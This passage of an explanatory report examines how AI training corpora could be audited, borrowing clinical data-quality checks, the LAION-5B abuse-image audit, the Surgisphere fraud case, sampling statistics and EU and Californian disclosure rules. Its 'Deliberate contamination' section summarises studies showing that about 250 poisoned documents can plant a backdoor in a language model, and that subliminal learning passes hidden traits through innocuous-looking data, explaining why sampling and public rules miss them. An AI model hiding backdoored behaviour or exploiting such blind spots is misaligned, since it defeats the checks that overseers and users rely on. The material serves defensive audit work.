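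They then ran the software before and after moving the database from an old version of the common format to a recent one. The overall pass rate rose from 84.78% to 88.88%, and the conformance pass rate from 80.73% to 88.09%. Some records were still in the wrong table, such as observations stored as procedures. The software performed more checks after the upgrade, so the before and after rates do not cover exactly the same tests. The upgrade brought the database closer to the standard format, but these figures do not show that its medical facts became more accurate.

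A high pass rate can also hide a large problem. When Blacketer and colleagues ran the Dashboard on insurance claims from Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, only 30 of 3,124 checks failed, yet 19.2% of the procedure records had no standard code. Medicaid usually covers dental care, and the team had forgotten to include the codes dentists use. The pass rate counts every failed check equally, whether it affects a handful of records or a fifth of a table.

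Rules can also raise false alarms. Lim, An and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records*, used other tools to examine records of 1.8 million patients at Gil Medical Center in South Korea. One rule flagged all 55,082,424 entries in a table because a field was blank, but that field gives the reason an entry is no longer valid, so it should be blank for valid entries. Ethnicity was also missing for every patient, because the common format's ethnicity field distinguishes Hispanic from non-Hispanic patients and Korean hospitals do not usually collect that information.

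Other findings at Gil were more useful. The database had no table for doctors' free-text notes, which makes it unsuitable for many studies that use language models. The monthly counts for 1,059 drug codes also changed by 100% at some point, possibly because the hospital failed to record some prescriptions or load them into the database. Someone who knew the hospital would have to find the cause.

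Passing every data-quality check shows only that the data met the rules being checked. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* reports that every completeness and plausibility check passed, and concludes that there were no missing data or implausible values. But the project accepted blank fields wherever the common format allows them.

The checks can pass invented data. *ETL* describes software for converting German health-insurance data to the common format. The software was tested on example data containing fictional procedure codes, and the converted data passed 1,063 of 1,071 conformance checks. Conformance is therefore weak evidence that the events in a database happened.

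### Records that pass every rule

Researchers who assess health data often examine only a few aspects of quality. The systematic review *Data Harmonization Methods and Data Quality Assessment for Integrating Routinely Collected Data* covers 69 studies, of which 32% reported on one aspect of quality, 42% on two and 26% on three. Completeness was the aspect most often reported, at 62%, and only 13% reported on consistency. Penev, Buchanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 studies in *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* and found broader coverage: 81% assessed completeness, 69% conformance and 62% plausibility. They still concluded that the field needed standard methods.

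Completeness checks are probably popular because completeness is easy to measure. Software can find a blank field without any medical information, but it needs more information to detect that a diagnosis is far too rare. Schuemie and colleagues recommend additional checks for each study, such as whether a new drug appears in the records before it went on sale.

Writing such checks by hand for every study takes a lot of work. Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records*, used language models to write them. Their system searches the medical literature for facts about a group of patients, such as how many people with diabetes also have high blood pressure. It turns each fact into a test, and a second model checks the figures. The system wrote 55 to 73 tests for each of four patient groups.

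The system found a real problem in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. The database stores diagnosis codes without their decimal points, so searches for the codes in their usual form found almost no patients with some common conditions. Standard checks had accepted the codes as valid text, but the system flagged the problem because so few patients appeared to have these conditions.

Most of its warnings were much less informative. In each group, 90% to 97% of the tests failed. A human reviewer found the expected figures correct for only 35% to 93% of the tests, depending on the group. Even among tests with correct figures, 87% to 100% failed, largely because the patients differed from the general population. Intensive-care patients, for example, are sicker than most people.

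One of the four groups consisted of synthetic patients. Every test with a correct expected figure failed for this group, but also for a group of real patients with kidney disease, so the failure rate could not distinguish invented patients from real ones. Girshovitz and colleagues did not design the system to detect fabrication, but an auditor might be tempted to use it that way. The tests would then need negative controls, which here means trustworthy datasets that ought to pass.

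*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) aims to help people choose suitable checks. It collects 60 measures of data quality for medical AI and explains when each applies. Most are for tables, images and measurements over time, so they are less useful for text.

The European Union plans to make quality assessments more visible. Regulation 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space, introduces a data quality and utility label for health datasets. Datasets collected with public funding must have one when their holders make them available for research and other secondary uses. The label covers six areas:

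1. documentation, including the source and format of the data
2. technical quality, including completeness, accuracy and consistency
3. how the holder manages quality, including audits and checks for bias
4. which people and periods the data cover
5. how quickly the holder can provide the data
6. changes to the dataset, including links to other datasets

Holders label their own datasets, but if the public body that grants access suspects that a label is inaccurate, it must investigate and can revoke the label. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, so there is little evidence yet on how well this will work. The power to revoke is the most relevant part for AI, because a developer's own assessment would be more credible if someone with access to the data could overrule it.

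### Conformance: licences and sources

The three categories can also organise checks on a training corpus. The following examples are an inference from the clinical rules:

| Category | Clinical check | Check on a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Every prescription comes from a listed provider | Every document comes from a source on the developer's list |
| Completeness | Few patients have no measurements | Every source on the list has documents in the corpus |
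| Plausibility | No treatment takes place more than 60 days after death | No web page has a crawl date after the stated cutoff |

The best evidence on conformance comes from MIT's audit of text datasets, published by the Data Provenance Initiative in the peer-reviewed paper *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). The audit found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of datasets and often gave the wrong one for others.

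Software could have found the missing licences by looking for blank fields, but people had to trace each dataset back to its creators and read the original terms to find the incorrect ones. Labels on the hosting sites were often more permissive than those terms. A dataset labelled for commercial use would pass a simple conformance check even if its creators had allowed only academic research. Licence checks therefore need validation against the original source as well as verification.

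Even a correct label can become outdated. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), from the same group, examined restrictions on the websites behind C4, a widely used web corpus. Within about a year, new restrictions on crawlers covered more than 5% of C4's text and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sites. To check whether a developer obeyed a website's opt-out, an auditor would need to know the crawl date and the site's instructions on that date. Checking the site today could produce false alarms and missed violations.

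### Completeness: missing and undeclared data

AI developers sometimes leave out training data by accident. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Anthropic attributed this partly to accidentally omitting a dataset from training, and the problem became much less severe after it restored the data.

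A completeness check could have caught this before training began. The developer would list every dataset it planned to use, with the expected number of documents, and software would compare the list with what the training program loaded. Such checks are standard in data engineering, and this one would also give an auditor something concrete to examine.

Wassell and colleagues recommend reporting each cause of missing data separately. They describe a database in which 15% of diagnosis codes are missing, partly because the clinic requires a diagnosis only for billable visits and partly because engineers failed to convert some codes. For a training corpus, a developer could likewise report separate counts of documents missing because a website blocked the crawler, documents removed by a filter, and documents lost through a software fault.

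Most disputes about AI data concern the opposite problem, material that should not be in the corpus. The Claude 4 system card also reports an example of this, in which an early version of the model repeated details from fictional scenarios in Anthropic's own safety research because published transcripts of the experiments had entered the training data.

Clinical completeness checks are designed to find missing data, not extra data. A stricter conformance rule requiring every document to have an identifier that leads to a source on the declared list would catch files that an engineer had added without recording them. It would not catch a developer that removed undeclared files before giving the corpus to an auditor, or that assigned those files a false source.

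### Plausibility: illegal material in LAION-5B

Plausibility is harder to apply to text and images from the web, much of which is false, strange or fictional. An auditor can instead check whether the content is plausible given the developer's description of it. If a developer says it has filtered out illegal material, for example, the auditor can look for material that a working filter should have removed.

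The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to online images with their captions. A German non-profit released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of the dataset for images of child sexual abuse. He used LAION's own safety scores to select likely candidates, then compared them with databases of digital fingerprints of known illegal images, so he did not have to view the candidates themselves. A Canadian child-protection organisation helped confirm the results.

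The audit found 3,226 suspected links, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching detects only images that the authorities already know about.

The suspected links made up about one in 1.8 million. With a failure threshold of 0.01%, the dataset could have contained 585,000 such links and still passed. A check for this material has to be what Sadowski calls fatal, with a threshold of zero.

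LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. Child-protection organisations then helped it identify and remove 2,236 links to suspected material, and in August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. People who had downloaded the original could use the new version to clean their copies, but neither the withdrawal nor the replacement changed the models that developers had already trained.

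The audit was possible because LAION had published its list. An outsider could not audit a closed corpus this way, though a developer could run the comparison itself under an auditor's supervision. The audit is a good example of validation because the reference came from organisations independent of the dataset's builders.

### Deliberate contamination

Accidental faults tend to leave patterns. If software drops the decimal point from a diagnosis code, it does so thousands of times, and the fault will show up in the percentage of malformed codes. Someone who deliberately corrupts a corpus has good reason to avoid such patterns and may need to change very little.

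In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how few malicious documents are needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular trigger. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added a small number of malicious documents to the training data. The backdoor they tried to plant was harmless and made the models produce gibberish in response to the trigger.

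About 250 documents were enough for the attack to work on every size of model, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Attacks with 100 documents did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Success in these experiments depended on the number of documents rather than their percentage of the corpus. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage, which would make large models harder to attack.

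The experiments did not show that the same number would work for frontier models, or for more complicated behaviour such as inserting security flaws into code. But their results are a serious problem for any check based on percentages or samples. If someone hid 250 malicious documents among the 9.7 billion web documents in the deduplicated Olmo 3 pool, a random sample of a million documents would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to sample about 116 million documents, and would then have to recognise a malicious one. If the corpus doubled in size and still held 250 malicious documents, the auditor would need to sample twice as many.

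Sampling still works well for faults that are serious only when widespread, such as the catalogue errors in the *Bartz* case. But it can miss a fault confined to 250 documents, which can matter even in a corpus of billions.

Even reading every document would sometimes miss a problem. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that one language model can pass traits to another through data that appear unrelated to those traits. In one experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format, then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

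Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. Language models asked to inspect the data could not reliably detect the hidden trait. The number lists would pass ordinary checks for conformance, completeness or plausibility, because each contained the right sort of numbers in the right format.

The effect, however, generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model or very similar ones, so the origin of synthetic data is more informative than its content. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4 and other models. An auditor would want to know which model generated each synthetic dataset, whether that model shared a base model with the one being trained, and whether it had known behavioural problems. These questions are an inference from the experiments, but a developer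 that keeps good records should be able to answer them.

### Why rules fail against an adversary

An attacker who knows the rules can write data that satisfy them. The Dashboard's rules and default thresholds are public, which helps hospitals correct their mistakes but would also help someone fabricate a convincing database. The same would be true of public rules for training corpora. A malicious document can have a valid source, a correct date and an ordinary length.

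The threat can also come from either an outsider or the developer. An outsider who plants documents on websites wants to deceive the developer, so the developer and the auditor both want to find them. A developer that hides its use of pirated books wants to deceive the auditor. It may control the data, the software and the thresholds, and it can leave the books out of the collection it submits. Better rules might help detect planted documents, but they cannot detect files that the auditor never receives.

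*Data Quality Assessments* (Foorthuis, 2026) distinguishes checks based on predefined rules from exploratory analysis, in which software looks for unusual patterns without being told what to expect. Exploratory analysis can find problems nobody thought to write a rule for, such as an odd phrase that appears in several hundred unrelated documents. But the web contains an enormous number of odd phrases, and Foorthuis stresses that unusual data are not necessarily wrong, so people have to judge the results. The method would also miss the lists of numbers in the owl experiment unless they differed from ordinary lists in a way the software could measure.

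If a developer gives an auditor checksums of its corpus (short codes calculated from each file's contents) before training, the auditor can later detect any change to the files. But as Foorthuis notes, checksums don't measure the quality of the contents. A corpus that already contained malicious documents would still match its checksums as long as nobody changed the files.

An auditor could make cheating harder by keeping some of the rules secret until the developer commits to a fixed version of the corpus. The auditor could also test the developer's filters by planting harmless documents that they should catch, much as Robach and colleagues add decoys to test record linkage. The share caught would measure the filters' sensitivity to that type of document, but not to attacks the auditor had not imagined.

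## Checking data against its source

Most automated rules test only what is in the database, so clinical auditors also compare the database with patients' charts, the records that doctors and nurses use during treatment.

Auditors can look up database entries in the charts to find entries that are wrong or invented, or look up events from the charts in the database to find missing ones.

### Source data verification in trials

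In a drug trial, hospital staff copy each patient's results into a form for the company running the trial. Source data verification means comparing the form with the chart. It comes in three versions:

- **Full:** a monitor checks every value for every patient.
- **Sampled:** a monitor checks a random selection of patients or values.
- **Risk-based:** monitors concentrate on the data that matter most, such as consent and the trial's main outcome, and on hospitals whose results look unusual.

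Full source data verification, which means checking every value against its original record, used to be common, but it takes a lot of work and corrects few values. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,168 trials. Staff corrected 3.7% of values after first entering them, and source data verification led to corrections of only 1.1% of values. Regulators now encourage a risk-based approach.

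Risk-based checks should find more of the serious errors for the same effort. But they can't give an error rate for the whole trial, because the monitor looks where errors are likely or harmful. Estimating that rate requires a random sample or a full check. Any check that sends someone to read the charts also helps confirm that the patients exist, a benefit that isn't reflected in the number of corrections.

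### The GEMINI study

Pasricha, Jung and colleagues combined automated checks with chart review in *Assessing the quality of clinical and administrative data extracted from hospitals* (2020). They tested GEMINI, a database of 245,559 admissions to general medicine wards at seven hospitals in Toronto and Mississauga between 2010 and 2017. GEMINI staff removed names and health card numbers before the data left each hospital, but gave every admission a code that the hospital could use to find the chart.

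The team began with seven automated checks. Software plotted or tabulated the data, and an analyst looked for anything odd. Every check found faults, including these:

| What the analyst looked at | Fault |
|---|---|
| Share of admissions with data in each table, over time | One hospital's emergency department data were missing for some admissions in 2015 |
| Amount of data over time | One hospital's transfusion records were missing for two periods |
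| Amount of data per admission | Radiology tests jumped at one hospital because the data included cancelled tests |
| Timing of events during a hospital stay | Patients at one hospital seemed to receive transfusions after going home |
| Blank fields over time | Sodium tests were missing because the software read their code, "NA", as a missing value |

The team traced each fault backwards, looking first for a mistake in their own processing and then for one in the hospital's files. If they found neither, they asked the hospital to extract the data again. If that didn't resolve the fault, someone read individual patients' charts to find the cause.

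After these repairs, a reviewer who could not see the GEMINI data recorded 23,419 values from the charts of 7,488 admissions. Some admissions were chosen at random, and others were targeted because a purely random sample would have contained too few rare events such as deaths and transfusions. When the reviewer's value differed from the one in GEMINI, the reviewer checked the chart again.

Across data types, 98% to 100% of values agreed, with sensitivity of 95% to 100% and positive predictive value of 93% to 100%. But the review also found that transfusion dates and times at one hospital were unreliable, a serious fault that all seven automated checks had missed. For these dates and times, sensitivity was only 66% and positive predictive value 75%. The checks had caught transfusions that seemed to happen after discharge at another hospital because all of that hospital's times had shifted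 together. The errors found in the review followed no pattern, so nothing in the plots looked wrong.

Pasricha and colleagues treated the chart as correct, so their comparison could not detect a mistake that a nurse had made in the chart. Charts can also be hard to interpret. In *How Well Do Discharge Diagnoses Identify Hospitalised Patients with Community-Acquired Infections?*, two experienced doctors independently read the same charts and agreed in only 84.1% of cases on whether the patient had an infection. In *Testing the Use of Data Drawn from the Electronic Health Record*, reviewers first judged each chart without seeing the computer's result, then saw it and explained any difference. This helps to separate errors in the data from errors by the reviewer.

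GEMINI now covers 31 hospitals, according to *Evaluating the process of care for persons admitted to Toronto area hospitals*, which still cites the 98% to 100% figure from the original seven. That figure is not evidence about the other 24.

### What the US drug regulator asks for

Companies sometimes use health records instead of a conventional trial to show that a drug works. In *Real-World Data* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the data in such studies to be traceable, meaning someone can find out where each item originated and how it reached the record. It also expects companies to verify data against the original source, such as a pathology report.

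The guidance follows the data through several stages. The last column below is an inference about what an auditor of a training corpus could request:

| Stage | What the FDA wants explained | Equivalent for a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Accrual (collecting the data) | The origin of each item, any changes to it, and when and why the data holder corrected errors or changed its methods | Each document's web address or supplier, the date of collection, and changes to the crawler |
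| Curation (putting the data into a standard form) | How people or software turned free text into coded fields, and how accurately they converted one coding system to another | The software that extracted the text, and how often it lost or garbled passages |
| Transformation (converting and combining the data) | The algorithms that cleaned the data, the handling of duplicates, and the rates of false and missed matches | The filters and deduplication settings, and their error rates |

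The FDA also asks how companies remove patients' identities without losing the ability to trace a record back. AI developers could face a similar problem with users' conversations, where an auditor would need to confirm that a user had allowed training without learning who the user was.

The guidance is not binding, and companies can propose other ways to meet the law's requirements. In clinical trials, however, FDA inspectors can copy original records and ask for the audit trail, the log of who changed what and when, according to GMP Compliance's *Data Integrity*. A company that invents its data therefore risks being asked for the charts behind it.

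### The Surgisphere affair

Surgisphere, a small company in Illinois, claimed to collect records electronically from hospitals around the world. Nobody asked it for the patients' charts until after *The Lancet* published a study of the company's data on 22 May 2020. The study covered more than 96,000 covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. About 15,000 of them had received the malaria drugs chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine, and 16% to 24% of these patients died, compared with 9% of the others.

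A commentary in The BMJ pointed out that the results were believable because both drugs can affect the heart's electrical activity. The World Health Organization paused its trials of hydroxychloroquine. Several Latin American governments changed their treatment policies because of Surgisphere's data, according to The Week's *Influential hydroxychloroquine data came from a small U.S. company*.

Doubts appeared within days. Watson (2020) was suspicious because the effect was so large: few drugs are that good at killing people. In an open letter, *Open Letter the statistical analysis and data integrity of Mehra et al* (2020), researchers listed further oddities in the paper:

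- Patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes varied surprisingly little between continents.
- Average hydroxychloroquine doses were 100 mg above the FDA's recommendation, although 66% of the data came from North America.
- The margins of error were too narrow. The one for Australia would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper reported.

Such clues can justify an investigation, but each might have an innocent explanation. Comparisons with the outside world were harder to explain away:

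| Surgisphere's data | Outside facts |
|---|---|
| 609 hospital patients in Australia by 14 April | 263 in the whole country, according to an expert quoted on 10 April |
| 73 deaths in five Australian hospitals by 21 April | 67 deaths in the whole country |
| 25% of Africa's covid-19 cases and 40% of its deaths | The open letter's signatories thought it unlikely that Surgisphere's hospitals had treated so many |

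The patient numbers come from StatsChat (2020), a New Zealand statistics blog. The death counts come from RACGP's *Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine trial*, and the African figures come from CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows*.

Surgisphere replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong continent and that only 63 of the patients were Australian, which removed the contradiction with the national figures. But Australia has few large hospitals, so anyone could still call them to ask whether they had supplied the data. As StatsChat describes, journalists from *The Guardian* contacted five hospitals in Melbourne and two in Sydney. The hospitals denied any involvement with the database, which Surgisphere's correction could not explain.

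The study did not name the hospitals, or even the countries. The BMJ's *Covid-19* reports that the authors refused to provide this information when the critics asked for it. The lead author, Mandeep Mehra, cited data-sharing agreements. Such secrecy is common and often legitimate, but here it prevented the simplest check.

Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel then arranged an independent review to find out where the data originated, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. According to their retraction notice, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020), Surgisphere refused to transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit, saying that this would breach client agreements and confidentiality. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the paper in early June because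 they could no longer vouch for the data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also retracted a paper based on Surgisphere's data.

The fourth author, Surgisphere's chief executive Sapan Desai, declined to comment on the retraction, according to the NHS's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*. The retraction did not prove that anyone had invented the data, because the reviewers never saw enough to decide.

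The reviewers needed the contracts as much as the dataset. With the dataset alone, they could have repeated the analysis and got the same answer even if every patient had been invented. Internal consistency cannot show that data are real or that they came from where their holder says. Showing this requires evidence that the holder does not control, such as a hospital's own records or its answer to a telephone call.

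### What the journals changed

*The Lancet* announced new rules in September 2020. FDAnews' *The Lancet Bolsters Standards for Research Based on Real-World Data* reports that for studies of large health databases, more than one author must access and verify the data. If a company and academics work together, at least one of these authors must be an academic. The journal also promised at least one reviewer who understands the type of dataset, and said it would ask reviewers about possible misconduct.

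The *New England Journal of Medicine* made no similar announcement at the time, according to 1619 Education, although its editor admitted that it should have used reviewers familiar with large hospital datasets. Some critics thought *The Lancet*'s changes were too weak. Mario Malički, a journal editor quoted in The Scientist's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal*, welcomed the changes but asked how the editors and reviewers had missed what other researchers saw as soon as the paper came out.

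The new rules make it harder for one person to control the data, as Desai apparently did. But a second author could study an invented dataset and find nothing wrong. The rules would be stronger if that author also had to contact some of the hospitals.

### When outside records disagree

Outside records used to check data have errors too. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths recorded by two neighbouring health systems in Texas and by a federal death file. Of the 904,581 patients known to both health systems, 19,691 had a death recorded in at least one source, but only 209 had one recorded in all three. The federal file was the only source for 3,972 of the deaths, and one of the health systems was the only source for 10,697.

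Much of the disagreement arises because hospitals often don't hear about patients who die elsewhere, and because the federal file lost about 4.2 million records in 2011 after a policy change. Some records must also be wrong or linked to the wrong person, because 449 of the 5,295 people listed as dead in the federal file visited a hospital more than a year after their recorded date of death.

A missing record is therefore weak evidence of fraud. The case against Surgisphere was much stronger because national figures, the hospitals' denials and the company's refusal to cooperate all suggested fraud.

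### Tracing web pages

Nobody seems to have published a source check of a frontier developer's training corpus, so what follows is mostly inference. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists general tools for checking digital documents, including hashes, digital signatures and comparison with several sources. A hash can show that a document is identical to the supplier's copy, but only if the auditor can get that copy.

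For web pages, an auditor could work as follows:

1. Choose documents at random from a fixed version of the corpus, and get the web address and crawl date of each from the developer.
2. Look for a copy from about the same date in a public archive, such as Common Crawl or the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If there is none, fetch the page again from the website.
3. Extract the text with the same software that the developer used.
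4. Measure the similarity of the two texts, and have a person read any pair that scores low.

If the developer took the page from Common Crawl, the text in the corpus should be nearly identical to Common Crawl's copy. If the developer used its own crawler, a match shows that the page existed and contained that text, but not when the developer collected it or whether the developer's copy came from that address. Common Crawl also keeps copies of the files websites use to instruct crawlers, so an auditor could often check whether a site had opted out at the time.

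Most web servers log visits, so a publisher could check its own logs to confirm that a company's crawler fetched a page on the stated date. This is the nearest equivalent to telephoning the hospitals. It would work best for recent crawls, because many sites delete their logs after a few weeks or months.

Pages also change, such as when a news site corrects an article or a shop replaces every price. An auditor could first run the comparison on pages from Olmo 3's training data, whose sources are public, as negative controls. If 5% of these genuine documents scored low, a similar percentage in another corpus would not be suspicious.

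The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer available ten years later. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, so copies of those pages survive there, but no archive covers the whole web. An auditor should count documents with no surviving copy as unverified instead of replacing them with ones that are easier to check. Otherwise, a developer could hide undeclared documents by giving them the addresses of dead pages.

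### Licences, purchases and suppliers

For data that a developer licensed or bought, the auditor needs to connect the contract, the delivery and the files in the corpus. A contract shows that the developer had permission to use some data and an invoice shows that it paid, but neither shows that the files in the corpus are the ones the supplier delivered.

Anthropic downloaded pirate libraries, then bought and scanned millions of printed books, according to the court's *Order on Fair Use*. It therefore had receipts for some titles that it had also pirated. An auditor who found one of these books in a corpus would have to compare the file with both copies to tell which one the developer used. Scanning errors, for example, might distinguish the two copies.

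The auditor should also write directly to suppliers, as financial auditors write to a company's bank. Suppliers must reply straight to the auditor, because the developer could otherwise alter or invent the reply. The auditor can ask what the supplier delivered, when, how many documents there were, and what uses it allowed. If a publisher delivered two million articles but the corpus labels three million as the publisher's, at least a million came from somewhere else, a contradiction of the same kind as Australia's impossible death count.

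Suppliers on the developer's list can confirm only their own data. A developer could declare every licensed source truthfully and still leave out a pirate library. The auditor should therefore also ask publishers who are not on the list for samples of their work and search the corpus for them. The search will still miss any files that the developer has withheld from the auditor.

### Synthetic data

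The immediate source of synthetic text is another model, so there is no original page to fetch. Running that model again will usually produce different text, because language models choose words partly at random. The company behind the model may also have withdrawn it.

A developer could make synthetic data traceable by saving the prompt, exact model version, settings and date for each document. If the model belonged to another company, that company's usage records might confirm that the developer had generated about as much text as it declared. If the model was the developer's own, as GPT-5.4 was for OpenAI, the developer controls both the data and the evidence of its source.

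An auditor with access to the model could still test the claim. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so the auditor could calculate how probable the text is under the declared model and under several others. Likelihood ratios would show which model was the most probable source. The test could be unreliable if someone had edited the text or if the models were very similar.

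In a source check on synthetic data, the prompt matters as much as the model. If a developer asks a model to rewrite a pirated novel, it is accurate to label the result as synthetic and written by the model, but only the prompt would reveal the novel. The check should therefore extend to any document the model was given.

### How much a clean sample proves

No auditor could trace billions of documents one at a time, so source checks have to rely on samples. Suppose a share *p* of the documents in a corpus are faulty. The chance that *n* documents chosen at random are all sound is:

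(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest fault rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. When *p* is small, the answer is close to:

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper limit of the fault rate with 95% confidence:

| Documents checked, all sound | Highest likely fault rate | Faulty documents this allows in a corpus of 10 billion |
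|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10,000 |

A clean sample of 3,000 documents would be good evidence that a developer had not invented a large part of its corpus. But it could easily miss several million pirated books, and even a clean sample of three million documents would not rule out the 250 malicious documents that are enough to plant a backdoor.

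The limit rises if the sample contains faults or if the check misses them. One faulty document among 3,000 raises it from 0.1% to about 0.16%, or 16 million documents. If reviewers recognise only half of the false sources they see, the limit for a sample of 3,000 with no detected faults doubles to 0.2%.

Unverified documents can make the fault rate far more uncertain. Suppose 750 of the 3,000 pages have vanished and no copy survives, while the other 2,250 match their sources. The auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.13% of the traceable documents are faulty. But if all the vanished pages were false, the fault rate for the whole corpus could be as high as 26%.

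A single random sample is also likely to miss small sources. If a licensed collection has one million documents in a corpus of 10 billion, a sample of 3,000 has about a one in four chance of including any of them. The auditor could instead draw a separate sample from each source and take larger ones from the sources in dispute, as Pasricha and colleagues did when they deliberately selected admissions with rare events. Sampling 3,000 documents from each of 20 sources would require 60,000 checks. Software could do most of these, and people would read only the documents that failed to match.

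## Public statements about training data and how they have been checked

Tracing documents to their sources requires access to the corpus. Most outsiders have only the developer's public statements, and until recently developers decided what to include in them. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now set a minimum for what developers must disclose. The resulting summaries describe the kinds of data a developer says it used, but readers can check very little of this.

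### The EU form

The AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even a free one, to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the compulsory form. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The form covers every stage of training:

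| Part of the form | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model version, types of data, size within a broad range, languages, latest collection date | Exact size and the share from each source |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for what types of data | Names of the licensors, and amounts |
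| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Crawled pages | Crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, collection dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other products, and which products | Amounts |
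| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, or a description if they are not on the market | Prompts and amounts |
| Other sources | A description of, for example, scanned books or answers written by hired workers | Amounts |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | How it selected data to make the model more capable |

The size ranges are wide. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3, trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range as a model trained on 2 billion. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own version of the form, criticizes the Commission for accepting these ranges instead of requiring exact figures.

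A developer could train on a large collection of books without naming it under the rule on public datasets. The developer has to name a dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used in training, and can describe smaller datasets in general terms. If a developer used 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million books at 100,000 tokens each. Books3, the collection of 196,640 files that the judge kept out of the *Bartz* case, would fall far below that threshold.

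The list of domains also has gaps. Developers need to list only the top 10% of the domains they crawled, so one that collected pages from 10 million domains would list a million. (Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.) A blogger whose site is not on the list cannot tell whether the developer ignored the site or took less from it than from others. Pages from Common Crawl count as a public dataset, so a site that the developer reached only through Common Crawl need not appear at all. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that developers were unsure of the 10% rule's scope. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

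The Commission left out these details mainly to protect trade secrets. It asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about the agreements they signed. That is reasonable for rightsholders, but an outside auditor cannot write to a supplier whose name is secret. Surgisphere caused the same problem when it refused to name its hospitals.

Regulators can get more information than the public, because the Act requires most developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Annex XI, this includes where the data came from, how many data points there are, and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that since August 2026 the AI Office has been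 able to demand documentation, order corrections and inspect models. The documentation is confidential, so it helps the public only if the AI Office compares it with the published summary.

### California's law

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists its 12 topics. They overlap with the EU form, but California also asks for:

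- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, although ranges and estimates are allowed for datasets that keep changing
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when the developer first used the data

A developer that answered these questions for each dataset would reveal more than the EU form requires. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", and developers have taken advantage of this. OpenAI's disclosure describes broad groups of data across its systems. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that copyright holders cannot tell from this disclosure whether OpenAI used their work. Orr also thinks copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to say as little as possible.

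The law has no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it by using California's Unfair Competition Law to sue developers whose summaries were missing or inadequate.

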